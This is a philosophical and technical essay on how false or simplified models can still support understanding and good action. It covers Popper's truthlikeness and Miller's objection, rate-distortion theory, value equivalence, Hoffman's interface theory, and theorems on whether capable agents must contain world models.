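Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such assumptions *felicitous falsehoods*. The gas model exemplifies a feature of real gases, that their pressure depends on how often molecules strike the walls. A more faithful model that included the size of every molecule and every collision would make this feature harder to see. Elgin concludes that a person's understanding of a subject can rest on false claims, and that replacing them with true ones would not always improve it.

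Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aim of Science* (2017), arguing that idealizations are everywhere in science and that researchers often make no effort to remove them. The world's causes are too complicated for human minds to follow all at once, so scientists look for patterns, and different idealizations bring out different patterns. For example, biologists often assume that a population is infinite, which removes the effects of chance on gene survival and shows what natural selection would do alone. On Potochnik's view, science aims at understanding rather than truth.

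Michael Strevens explains the same practice without treating falsehood as a source of understanding. Collisions between molecules make no difference to Boyle's law, because on average just as many molecules reach the container's wall with collisions as without them. When physicists assume that there are no collisions, they signal that collisions don't matter here. In Nguyen and Frigg's terms, the key translates "the molecules never collide" into "collisions do not affect how pressure varies with volume", which is true of a thin gas. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa likewise argue that the false parts of a model are at most convenient, and that only its true implications contribute to understanding.

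A harder case for this reply is the Ising model, which physicists use to study how a metal becomes magnetic as it cools. It represents the metal as a grid of tiny magnets, each of which tends to line up with its neighbours. In a finite grid, every quantity changes smoothly with temperature, so a truly abrupt change requires an infinite grid. No piece of metal has infinitely many atoms, so the model's explanation of the abrupt change seems to depend on a false assumption.

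But the larger a finite grid is, the steeper the change becomes. In a grid with as many magnets as a metal bar has atoms, no instrument could distinguish the change from an abrupt one. The infinite grid is informative about the bar because of the truth that a very large grid behaves almost exactly like an infinite one. So the reply seems right about what makes an idealized model accurate. Elgin and Potochnik are still right that people may need the falsehood to reach the truth, since nobody could have found Boyle's law by tracking each molecule.

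### Can one false theory be closer to the truth than another?

Newton thought his theory was true of every body in the universe, not an idealization, and he was wrong. Karl Popper expected Einstein's theory to turn out false too, but he wanted to be able to say it was nearer the truth than Newton's. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) quotes Popper as saying that Einstein sometimes wished to say this too. The idea seems harmless in everyday examples. The solar system has eight planets, so someone who says there are nine is closer to the truth than someone who says there are nine billion.

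In 1963, Popper published a definition of this closeness, which philosophers call *truthlikeness* or verisimilitude. It compares theories by their consequences, meaning everything that follows logically from them. Under his definition, theory *A* is closer to the truth than theory *B* if *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences and no false ones that *B* lacks, and either *A* has at least one true consequence that *B* lacks or *B* has at least one false consequence that *A* lacks.

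In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. To see why, suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast *A* is "not hot, rainy, windy", and forecast *B* is "not hot, not rainy, not windy". *A* looks better because it gets the rain and the wind right.

*A* has a true consequence that *B* lacks, "it is rainy". But *A* also implies that it is not hot, so it gains a false consequence that *B* lacks, "it is rainy and not hot". *A* avoids one of *B*'s false consequences, "it is not rainy", but it also loses one of *B*'s true ones, "if it is not hot, it is not rainy". Logicians count that conditional as true because it is in fact hot.

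The same steps work for any two false theories. If *A* has a true consequence that *B* lacks, we can join it to one of *A*'s falsehoods with "and". If *B* has a false consequence *g* that *A* lacks, we can take one of *A*'s falsehoods, *f*, and form "if *f*, then *g*". Counting consequences does not help either, because *A* and *B* each have 64 true ones and 64 false ones if we treat logically equivalent sentences as the same.

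If we compared theories only by their true consequences, as Popper considered doing, adding any claim to a false theory would move it closer to the truth or leave it equally close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example that "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be an improvement on "there are nine planets".

Tichý proposed a different approach, which Graham Oddie developed. They measure how much the situation a theory describes differs from the actual one. A complete forecast's distance from the truth is its number of errors divided by the number of basic facts, which here is three. "Not hot, rainy, windy" has one error, so its distance is 1/3. "Not hot, not rainy, windy" has two, so its distance is 2/3. "Not hot, not rainy, not windy" is wrong about all three facts, so its distance is 1.

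If a forecast leaves some facts open, we average the errors across all the kinds of weather it allows. "It is either hot or not hot" allows all eight combinations, which average 1.5 errors out of three, so its distance from the truth is 1/2. The false forecast "not hot, rainy, windy" has only one error, so it is closer to the truth than this true but empty one, which seems right.

Averaging sometimes ranks a more informative truth below a less informative one, which Popper would have rejected. "It is hot or not rainy" is more informative than "it is hot or not rainy or windy", but its average distance from the truth is 0.50 rather than about 0.48. This ranking may be acceptable. For example, "there are 8 planets or 20" is more informative than "there are 8 planets, or between 10 and 20", but only because it rules out 10 to 19, which are all closer to the true number than 20 is. It is hard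 to see why ruling those out should bring anyone closer to the truth.

### The same weather in other words

Miller objected mainly to counting errors at all. He introduced two new words for weather. Weather is *minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cool and dry, and *arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cool and still. Together with "hot", these words can describe any combination of heat, rain and wind. Today is hot, rainy and windy, so in the new vocabulary it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The forecasts translate as follows.

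| Forecast | Errors | Same forecast in Miller's words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The best and worst forecasts have swapped places, although neither the weather nor the forecasts have changed. A forecast's distance from the truth apparently depends on which of these vocabularies we use, but whether it is true does not.

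There is no logical reason to prefer our words to Miller's. Defining his words with "if and only if" doesn't make them more complicated than ours, because someone who grew up with his words could define ours in the same way. They could say that it is rainy if and only if "it is hot" and "it is minnesotan" are both true or both false.

Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. He thought that a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are its neighbours, and that Miller's words change the neighbours. If so, the forecasts in the right-hand column are not translations of those on the left, and there is no reversal. But the odd result is that two forecasters in the same rain with the same instruments could make what look like the same predictions, and one would be close to the truth and the other far from it merely because they had learned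 different words.

Another reply is that only some words match real divisions in nature, as Lewis argued in his answer to Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes truthlikeness hard to estimate unless we know which words do. If you learn only that it is raining, you can tell in ordinary words that "not hot, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "not hot, not rainy, windy", because the forecasts differ only about the rain. In Miller's words they differ only about whether the day is minnesotan, which you cannot tell without also knowing whether it is hot.

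But we can look for evidence about which words to use. Rain wets the pavement on hot days and cool ones. Minnesotan weather has no comparable effect of its own, since a hot, wet day and a cool, dry day have little in common. The two vocabularies are logically symmetrical, but the one with "rain" describes causes better, which is a good reason to count errors about rain. This may not settle cases in physics, where we can formulate Newton's mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as the basic quantities.

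Miller's argument is less of a problem for Giere's idea of accuracy, which doesn't depend on a single score. Someone who says that a forecast is accurate must say in what respects, and once she has chosen rain and wind, redescribing the weather does not change whether the forecast got them right. Her choice can depend on what she needs the forecast for, though how far we can judge a model by decisions alone is a separate question. But she can't combine all the respects into a total score without defending her choice of what to count.

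Einstein's theory can still be better than Newton's in specific respects. For starlight that just grazes the sun, Newton's theory predicts a bend of about 0.87 seconds of arc and Einstein's about 1.75, and the measurements match Einstein's prediction. For an apple falling from a tree, the two predictions are so close that nobody could measure the difference.

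## How much detail can an agent discard and still act well?

An engineer who designs cranes can ignore the difference between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's, because none of her decisions depends on it. An agent with a small memory needs to ignore many such differences. Information theorists have worked out how much memory an agent saves by accepting a given amount of error. Researchers in learning and perception have asked what an agent can discard without acting any worse.

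### Eleven mistakes in a hundred coin flips

Suppose you have to store the results of a long series of fair coin flips. A perfect record takes one bit per flip. If you have room for only half a bit per flip, you could store every other flip and guess the rest. Half of your guesses would be wrong, which is a quarter of the whole record. A better method gets only 11% wrong.

Claude Shannon introduced the theory of this trade-off in 1948 and named its central quantity, the *rate-distortion function*, in 1959, according to Gibson (2018), in *Special Issue on Rate Distortion Theory and Information Theory*. The function, written R(D), is the fewest bits per item that can keep the average error, or *distortion*, at or below D. For a fair coin and error rates up to one half,

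R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

H(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so tolerating 11% errors halves the bits needed.

The formula comes from a counting argument. A series of 100 flips can turn out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. You write a list of approved records in advance and afterwards store only the number of the record closest to what happened. Each record will do for the roughly 2⁴⁷ series that differ from it in at most 11 places. Covering every possible series therefore requires at least 2¹⁰⁰ / 2⁴⁷ = 2⁵³ records, and storing a number from a list that long takes 53 bits. Shannon proved that for very long series, a list only slightly longer than this minimum is enough.

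A small version of the method works on three flips at a time. The list contains only "three heads" and "three tails", and you use one bit to store whichever is closer. Six of the eight possible series then have one error and two have none, so on average 25% of the recorded flips are wrong. If you had used the bit to store one flip and guessed the other two, 33% would be wrong on average.

The first few errors save the most memory. Accepting 1% errors instead of none saves 8% of the bits, but going from 11% to 12% saves only another 3%. The theory gives the lowest possible error for each size of memory. As *Optimal forgetting*, a paper on human memory, stresses, it does not identify a single best code, so how much error to accept is a separate decision.

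### When some mistakes cost more than others

The distortion can be any function *d*(*x*, *x̂*) that measures the loss from treating *x* as if it were *x̂*, not just a count of errors. A forager who takes an edible mushroom for a poisonous one loses a meal, but one who makes the opposite mistake may die. If we set these losses at 1 and 1,000, the best use of a small memory will produce many mistakes of the first kind and very few of the second. R(D) is now the fewest bits per item that keep the average loss from bad decisions at or below D.

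The cognitive scientist Chris Sims applied this version of the theory to human perception in 2016. One of his test cases was an old task in which people hear one of a numbered set of tones and say which it was. George Miller's 1956 review had put the limit for pitch at about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to naming six tones without error. Sims treated the listener as a channel with limited capacity that makes the cost of its mistakes as low as it can. The probability that such a channel reports *x̂* when the tone was *x* is proportional to

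*p*(*x̂*) · e^(−*s* · *d*(*x*, *x̂*)),

where *p*(*x̂*) is how often it reports *x̂* overall, and *s* is larger for a channel with more capacity. Each extra unit of cost therefore makes a confusion less likely by the same factor.

In 2018 Sims used this result to explain a regularity that Roger Shepard had described in 1987. People and other animals often respond to a new thing as they would to a familiar one, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially as the two become less alike. Sims argued that any system that uses a limited capacity efficiently will behave this way. But researchers usually cannot observe how harmful a perceptual mistake is to someone, so they have to infer this from the mistakes themselves. The inferred harms are therefore not independent evidence that the mistakes are efficient. A better test is to change how harmful the mistakes are and see whether people start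 making different ones.

### States that call for the same action

An agent that must treat some states of the world alike loses least by merging states that call for the same decisions. Computer scientists call this *state abstraction*. A thermostat, for example, treats all rooms at 15 °C alike, whatever furniture they contain.

An agent sometimes has to distinguish two states even when the same action is best in both now. Suppose a courier has a parcel for either number 12 or number 40 Mill Lane. The route to Mill Lane is the same for both addresses. If she can reread the label when she gets there, she can forget the number until then, much as people copying coloured blocks could forget a pattern that was still in view. If the label has come off, she has to remember the number all the way, even though it doesn't affect her route to Mill Lane.

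A safe rule is to merge two states only if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of merged states with the same probabilities. An agent that follows this rule can plan using only the groups without losing any reward. But the rule is strict, and an agent that has only a few kinds of decision to make may be able to use a much simpler model.

### The bus that never takes half an hour

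A commuter can take a bus or a train to work. The bus takes 20 minutes half the time and 40 minutes the other half, depending on traffic. The train always takes 35. She models the bus as always taking 30 minutes, though it never does.

| | Actual bus | Bus in her model | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average journey | 30 min | 30 min | 35 min |
| Chance of arriving within 36 minutes | 50% | 100% | 100% |

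If she cares only about her average journey time, she can use the model to compare the bus correctly with the train, a taxi or anything else whose average she knows. But suppose she has an exam in 36 minutes. In her model, both the bus and the train get her there on time and the bus is faster, so she takes the bus, which has an even chance of making her late.

Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition of what is right about her model. An agent that plans ahead needs to estimate how good each state is, given some policy π for choosing actions. It does this by repeatedly applying a *Bellman update*, which takes a function *v* that assigns a value to each state and computes

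new value of a state = expected reward now + γ × expected *v* of the next state,

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that sets how much the future counts. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the same updates as the environment for all of them. The commuter's model is value equivalent when *v* is the journey time with a minus sign, but not when *v* is 1 for arriving within 36 minutes and 0 for arriving later.

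Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited resources should use them on a model of this kind rather than on predicting everything it observes. They think this principle explains the success of several programs, including MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi without being told the rules. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that older methods learn a model without regard to what it is for, so they may spend effort on irrelevant parts of the environment.

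Every new task narrows the choice of models. Suppose the commuter knows only that the bus takes 20, 30 or 40 minutes, with unknown probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* that add up to 1. To get average journeys right, her model must satisfy 20*a* + 30*b* + 40*c* = 30. Many models do, including one in which the bus always takes 30 minutes. To get the exam right as well, her model must also satisfy *a* + *b* = 1/2. The only solution to all three equations is *a* = 1/2, *b* = 0, *c* = 1/2, which are the true probabilities. Two independent tasks are therefore enough to determine the true probabilities of three outcomes, while a thousand outcomes would require 999 tasks.

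In general, as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models are value equivalent, until only the perfect model remains. But an agent with a single goal does not need every function. The 2021 paper considers models that only have to get the long-run value of each policy right, for one fixed system of rewards. Many different models can do this for every possible policy, and all of them are good enough to find the best policy. So an agent can ignore the colour of the bus, whatever policy it follows, provided that colour never affects its rewards.

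### A mechanic with three memory states

The commuter's false model does her no harm until the exam. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2026) studies a learner for whom every loss of detail matters, because each state of the world calls for a different action. The world is in one of *N* states and never changes, and the learner has *M* memory states. In each period she guesses the state of the world, receives a clue, and may then move to another memory state. No clue is conclusive, and she never finds out whether a guess was right. With unlimited memory, she would eventually become certain of the true state.

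A mechanic knows that one of two parts is faulty, and each day she gets a clue that points to the faulty part two times out of three. If she has only two memory states, she can do no better than believe the latest clue, so she will be wrong a third of the time no matter how many clues she gets.

A third memory state lets her be in doubt. When she is convinced that one part is faulty, a clue against it occasionally puts her in doubt, and she then returns to her old view or adopts the other, depending on the next clue. Changing her mind now takes two contrary clues in a row. The less often she lets a clue put her in doubt, the closer her error rate gets to one in five. It never quite reaches one in five, because if no clue could put her in doubt, she would keep her first conviction forever.

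Now suppose there are three suspect parts, all equally likely to be faulty, and she still has three memory states. Each clue points to the faulty part half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. If she always believes the latest clue, she is right 50% of the time. She does better to never suspect the third part and use all three memory states to decide between the other two. She is then right almost 80% of the time when one of those two is faulty and never when the third is, or about 53% of the time overall. But if a clue is more than three times as likely to point to the faulty part as to a given working part, she does better to believe the latest clue.

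Leung proves that for a fixed number of possibilities, the loss shrinks to zero exponentially in *M*/*N* as memory grows. His proof gives each possibility its own row of memory states leading out from a shared centre. A clue in favour of the current possibility moves the learner one step outwards, and a clue in favour of another has a small chance of moving her one step back. Longer rows make lasting mistakes rarer. This design uses memory much more efficiently than storing the clues. If there are ten kinds of clue, remembering just the last six takes a million memory states.

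If the number of possibilities grows too, the loss still vanishes as long as memory grows faster. If memory grows only in proportion, the learner ends up almost always wrong, even with a thousand memory states for each possibility. Evidence that can single out one possibility among ten is too weak to single out one among a million, and the memory available for each stays the same. Leung assumes that no clue is overwhelmingly strong and that no small group of possibilities is much more likely than the rest. If there were such a group, the learner could concentrate on it.

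In a big world, where memory is scarce relative to the number of possibilities, the best learner ignores possibilities that are unlikely, unimportant or hard to tell apart from others. Leung points out that this behavior resembles some well-known biases. A manager who is confident of his own ability may never consider that it is low, and learn only about his teammate's. An investor may treat analysts' forecasts as independent because it is hard to tell whether the analysts are copying one another. Two people who ignore different possibilities can see the same evidence forever and never agree, even if they began with the same beliefs and differ only in how much memory they have.

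These habits can therefore be the best use of a small memory, but that isn't evidence that people have them for this reason. Leung cites experiments by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann in which people stopped neglecting correlations when the problem became extremely simple, which fits his account. However, his learner chooses her rule in advance, knowing how likely each possibility is and how informative the clues are. People who lack this knowledge may ignore the wrong things. Leung's learner also never sees the results of her mistakes, whereas the manager may lose contracts because of his.

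### The beetle and the beer bottle

Males of one species of Australian jewel beetle try to mate with discarded beer bottles, apparently because the glass is shiny and brown like a female's wing cases. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman uses the beetle to argue that evolution makes perception useful rather than true, in humans as well as insects. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, he claims that natural selection generally drives accurate perception to extinction. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon may be blue and in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is neither. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits. Hoffman thinks even space and time may belong to the human desktop and not to the world behind it.

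Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) supported this view with simulations of competing perceivers, and argued that an interface also saves information, time and energy. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez (2019) rebuilt the model with bananas. A banana's colour runs from 0 (green) through yellow to 1 (black), and its food value is highest at 0.5. The perceiver has four ranked signals. It sees three bananas and takes the one with the highest-ranked signal, breaking ties at random.

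Hoffman and his colleagues call a perceiver truthful if its signals preserve the order of what they stand for, which is a simple kind of structural correspondence. In the banana model, the highest signal must therefore cover every banana past a certain ripeness, so the perceiver cannot tell a ripe banana from a rotten one. The best truthful perceiver earns 0.48 on average. A perceiver earns 0.67 if it gives the highest signal only to bananas near the peak and each other signal to two bands, one on either side of the peak. Part of this gap arises because the perceiver must take the highest-ranked signal. A truthful perceiver free to prefer a middle-ranked signal could avoid the black bananas.

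Hoffman's group also has a theorem, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2020), that compares two strategies for choosing between things by how they look. With the "Truth" strategy, an agent works out the most probable state of each thing and acts as if that were its actual state. With the "Fitness-only" strategy, the agent averages the payoff over all the states each thing might be in.

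Suppose an animal has to choose between two pools. The murky one has a 40% chance of being stagnant and worth nothing, a 30% chance of being fresh, and a 30% chance of being slightly salty. Fresh or slightly salty water is worth 10. The clear pool is certainly worth 3. An animal using the Truth strategy treats the murky pool as stagnant, its most likely state, and so chooses the clear one and gets 3. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy chooses the murky pool because it is worth 6 on average. Prakash and colleagues prove that the Fitness-only strategy does consistently better, and find that more complex perceptual systems increase the pressure against the Truth strategy.

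But both animals have the same perceptions and assign the same probabilities to the state of each pool. They differ only in how they use those probabilities. The theorem therefore counts against acting on a single best guess, which decision theorists already advise against and which someone who thinks perception is accurate need not defend. Hoffman could reply that an animal might evolve to store an average payoff for each appearance and not use probabilities at all. That would work as long as the payoffs stayed the same, and the theorem does assume a fixed payoff function that the animal knows.

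### A frog with two uses for a pool

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If laying eggs were all that mattered, the frog could see very fresh and very salty pools as the same, since both are equally bad. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, so it has to tell fresh pools from salty ones. Hoffman and Manish Singh had considered in 2012 whether having more goals would make perception more truthful, and saw no principled reason why it should.

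Martínez tests this with a model based on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. The best trees have a weak smell if their bark is dark and a strong smell if it is light. The beetle sees the bark separately, so its sense of smell has to serve both cases. Signals tuned to one kind of tree score 0.40, and signals meant to mark what is good for either kind score 0.44. Signals that preserve the order of the smells score 0.66, because the beetle can look for a low signal on dark trees and a high one on light trees. These truthful signals score lower than the others only when the best smells for the two kinds of tree are nearly the same.

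Berke and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations like Hoffman's, but with more than one task. Each of 1,000 agents saw eleven amounts of a resource, each as one of two colours. The agent knew which task it was doing, worked out which colour was better for that task, and took something of that colour. Agents that earned more left more offspring, which inherited their colour scheme with occasional mutations. The researchers counted a scheme as truthful if it had a single boundary, such as red for amounts up to five and green for the rest.

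After 1,500 generations, truthful schemes were the most common in only 8% of runs with one task and 12% of runs with five, but in most runs with 200 tasks and 97% of runs with 2,000. The variety of the tasks mattered more than their number. With only two tasks whose payoffs hardly overlapped, truthful schemes were the most common in every run.

These results depend on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If pools looked different to the frog when it was hungry, it could have a separate interface for each goal. Berke and colleagues think human perception does not change with goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that this view is controversial and make their argument conditional on it.

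The results also depend on similar amounts having similar payoffs. If payoffs varied at random from one amount to the next, perceiving the amount would be useless. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, prove that payoffs almost never preserve an order like "more" and "less" when the world has many states. But their proof counts every possible payoff function, including ones in which a pinch of salt is deadly, two pinches are ideal and three are deadly.

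*Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint by Dalla Riva, combines Hoffman's result, which is the case of one task, with Berke's, which is the case of many. It measures how much it matters to tell two states apart with a distance, which is the squared difference between their payoffs in each task, averaged over all the tasks. Suppose two pools are equally good for eggs but worth 0.8 and 0.1 for larvae, and the frog spends half its time on each task. The distance between the pools is then ½ × 0² + ½ × 0.7² = 0.245. An agent can merge two states without loss only if the distance between them is zero. Adding a task can require new distinctions but never removes the need for old ones.

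An agent with plenty of signals could satisfy this condition without preserving any order, by giving each pool a colour at random. Berke's agents had only two colours, so they had to use the same colour for different amounts. Neighbouring amounts have similar payoffs in nearly every task, so merging them loses the least payoff, and it also keeps the order intact.

Berke and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that humans "perceive the world as it is, after all", since the truthful agents in their simulations could see little more than whether there was a lot of something or not much. Both their simulations and Hoffman's assume that the world contains ordered amounts, so we can't use either to test whether space and time are features of the world or only of how we perceive it.

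Berke and colleagues allow that Hoffman may be right about animals with very few goals, such as a dung beetle with its ball of dung. The male jewel beetle may be another example. Until people started throwing away bottles, nearly every large, shiny brown thing it met was presumably a female, so being able to tell glass from wing cases would not have changed what it did.

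## Must a capable agent carry an accurate model of its world?

An agent that has to do more than a jewel beetle does presumably needs a better model of its surroundings, and several researchers have tried to prove this. If there were a proof, neuroscientists would know that brains contain models even before anyone found one, and engineers would know that a robot needs a model to cope with a wide range of tasks.

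### The greenhouse and the cellar

The best-known early attempt to answer this question came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators, which keep a system steady, as a thermostat does a room's temperature. They concluded that a brain must form a model of its environment, so far as it is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive.

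Conant and Ashby proved something more modest. Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is cold, mild or hot. A regulator can heat the greenhouse, cool it or do nothing, and its action and the weather together determine the temperature inside. They call a regulator successful if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as low as possible, or in other words makes the outcome as predictable as possible. The entropy is zero if the greenhouse is always at 20 °C, and one bit if it is at 20 °C half the time and 25 °C the other half.

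On mild days, the regulator might sometimes do nothing, which gives 20 °C, and sometimes heat, which gives 25 °C. It could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever temperature is already more common. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each kind of weather. It might still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, but a simpler regulator would always take the same one. So the simplest of the best regulators has a fixed action for each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

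A rule such as "heat when it is cold, cool when it is hot" cannot forecast tomorrow's weather, so it is not a model in the usual sense. The rule may even prescribe the same action in every state. If thick walls keep a cellar at 12 °C whatever the weather, they count as a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby remarked that "model" had so many definitions that one could seemingly make almost any claim true by adjusting the definition. They also allowed that some of the best regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complex.

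### A note for the night shift

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also points out that the original proof lets the regulator see the exact state of the system, so the regulator has nothing to work out. In his repaired version, information arrives in two parts, and the agent has to store something from the first before it sees the second.

For example, a nurse going off duty leaves a note about a patient who she thinks has a 70% chance of an infection. If the night nurse will only have to decide whether to give a drug that is worth giving when the chance is above 50%, the note only needs to contain "give the drug", and it would be the same if the chance were 90%. If the night nurse may also have to decide about a second drug, worth giving only above 80%, the note must distinguish 70% from 90%. If the night nurse might face a decision with any threshold, the note must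 contain the probability itself.

Wentworth proves a general version of this for an agent that makes the best possible decisions while storing as little as it can. The proof also requires that any two different sets of probabilities about the system's state call for different actions in at least one possible later decision. The agent then has to store, in some code, exactly the probabilities that the first instalment supports. This is a model in a much more ordinary sense, although it describes the system's state and not how the state will change. The conditions are strict. A nurse who only had to make nearly the best decisions could round her figure to the nearest ten per cent, and one who faced few kinds of decision could leave out more, as the commuter did with her value-equivalent model of the bus.

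Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, respond that an observer can still interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. But being able to interpret an agent this way does not show that it has one.

### Fifty pushes at a sticking door

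Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask instead what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. "World model" has no settled meaning, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that some uses are broad enough to cover any policy for choosing actions. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate of how the environment changes, not a record of its present state.

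The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions. For each state *s*, action *a* and next state *s′*, there is a fixed probability *P* that taking *a* in *s* leads to *s′*. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, and the number of steps is its *depth*. Goals can also offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ, a form of regret, if its chance of achieving every goal of depth up to *n* is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

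Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how such an agent would act on each goal can work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability *P*, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by giving the agent choices and observing what it does. Suppose a door sticks and opens on only 30% of pushes, and we want to work out this figure from a robot's choices. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. In fifty pushes, it must either open the door at most *k* times after pressing a red button, or open it more than *k* times after pressing a blue one. The button it presses first shows which alternative it is aiming for.

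Blue is almost certain to succeed if *k* is 0, and red is certain to succeed if *k* is 50, so the robot has to switch somewhere in between. In fifty pushes, the door opens at most 14 times with probability 45% and at most 15 times with probability 57%. A perfect agent therefore chooses blue up to *k* = 14 and red from *k* = 15, and 15/50 gives the correct estimate of 0.30. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Such an agent could switch to red at 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 0.28 and 0.32.

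Each push takes two steps, reaching the door and getting the stated result. Pressing the button once adds another step, so a goal with fifty pushes has depth 101. For that depth and δ = 0.1, the bound is as follows.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |

An agent that often fails can still need an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, an agent's chance of success may be as low as a tenth of the best possible, but goals of depth 901 give the same bounds as in the table.

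For an event with a probability of 0.01, the possible error is larger than the probability, so the estimate may be zero. There is a 61% chance that such an event never happens in fifty tries, so an agent that knows about the event and an agent that thinks it impossible would both bet on "never". The goals would need a depth of about 22,000 for the bound to guarantee an estimate between 0.009 and 0.011.

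Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents, and agents with only short goals, can leave some rare events out of their models. The bound, however, shows only that the theorem does not guarantee that the models include these events. An agent that thought a rare event impossible would do badly at a goal that offered a choice between that event and an even rarer one, so an agent that is good at every goal of depth 101 may have to know more than the bound implies. But an agent that does well on ordinary journeys may still not have learned about a rare event such as a brake failure.

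### Coin tosses and blindfolds

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as opening the door once or failing to open it several times in a row. With the sticking door, a perfect agent prefers three failures (34%) to one opening (30%), but prefers one opening to four failures (24%). These two choices alone place the door's probability of opening between 27.6% and 31.8%. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound.

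The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes extends it to agents that do, as long as δ is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could choose between red and blue by tossing a coin, regardless of *k*. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random and pushes whatever is in front of it will eventually push the door fifty times. To choose between red and blue, the robot has to know how often the door opens, but it needs no other knowledge and might never find out that it has achieved its goal.

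As Cifuentes points out, this happens because the goals are about the true states. If the goals were only about what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could do perfectly well without knowing any of the probabilities. But some real goals are about true states. A doctor, for example, wants her patient to be cured, not just to look cured.

### Agents that need no model

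Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern what happens immediately after its first action. Suppose it has to open a door with one of two buttons and presses the left one. This is the right choice whether the left and right buttons work 90% and 60% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time. The agent's choices can show which action is better, but they put no limits on any single probability.

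Herbert, the can-collecting robot from Brooks's laboratory, was close to this kind of agent. The theorem that Richens and colleagues present as an answer to Brooks is only a partial one, because it is about agents that must commit to a choice before they can look. In the proof, the robot must press a button before it has touched the door. If it could try the door fifty times first, it would not need to know in advance how often the door opens.

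### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then used the agents' choices to recover the probabilities. Their set of questions was simpler than the one in the proof and similar to Cifuentes's. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, so the method can work in conditions the theorem does not cover.

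However, the researchers had designed these agents to build an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a model that is already there. Tests in which researchers look for a model in a trained network's internal activity are better evidence on whether agents learn a model when they aren't designed to build one.

Longer goals helped mainly the agents with more training. When the maximum depth rose from 10 to 600, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for the best-trained agents, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for the least-trained. This is presumably because longer goals reveal an agent's own estimates more precisely, and the least-trained agents still had poor estimates after 500 steps. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts well by the standards of its own model, the same questions recover that model, whether or not it is true.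 So we can learn about the environment from an agent's choices only if we know that the agent succeeds there, and otherwise we can learn at most what the agent believes.

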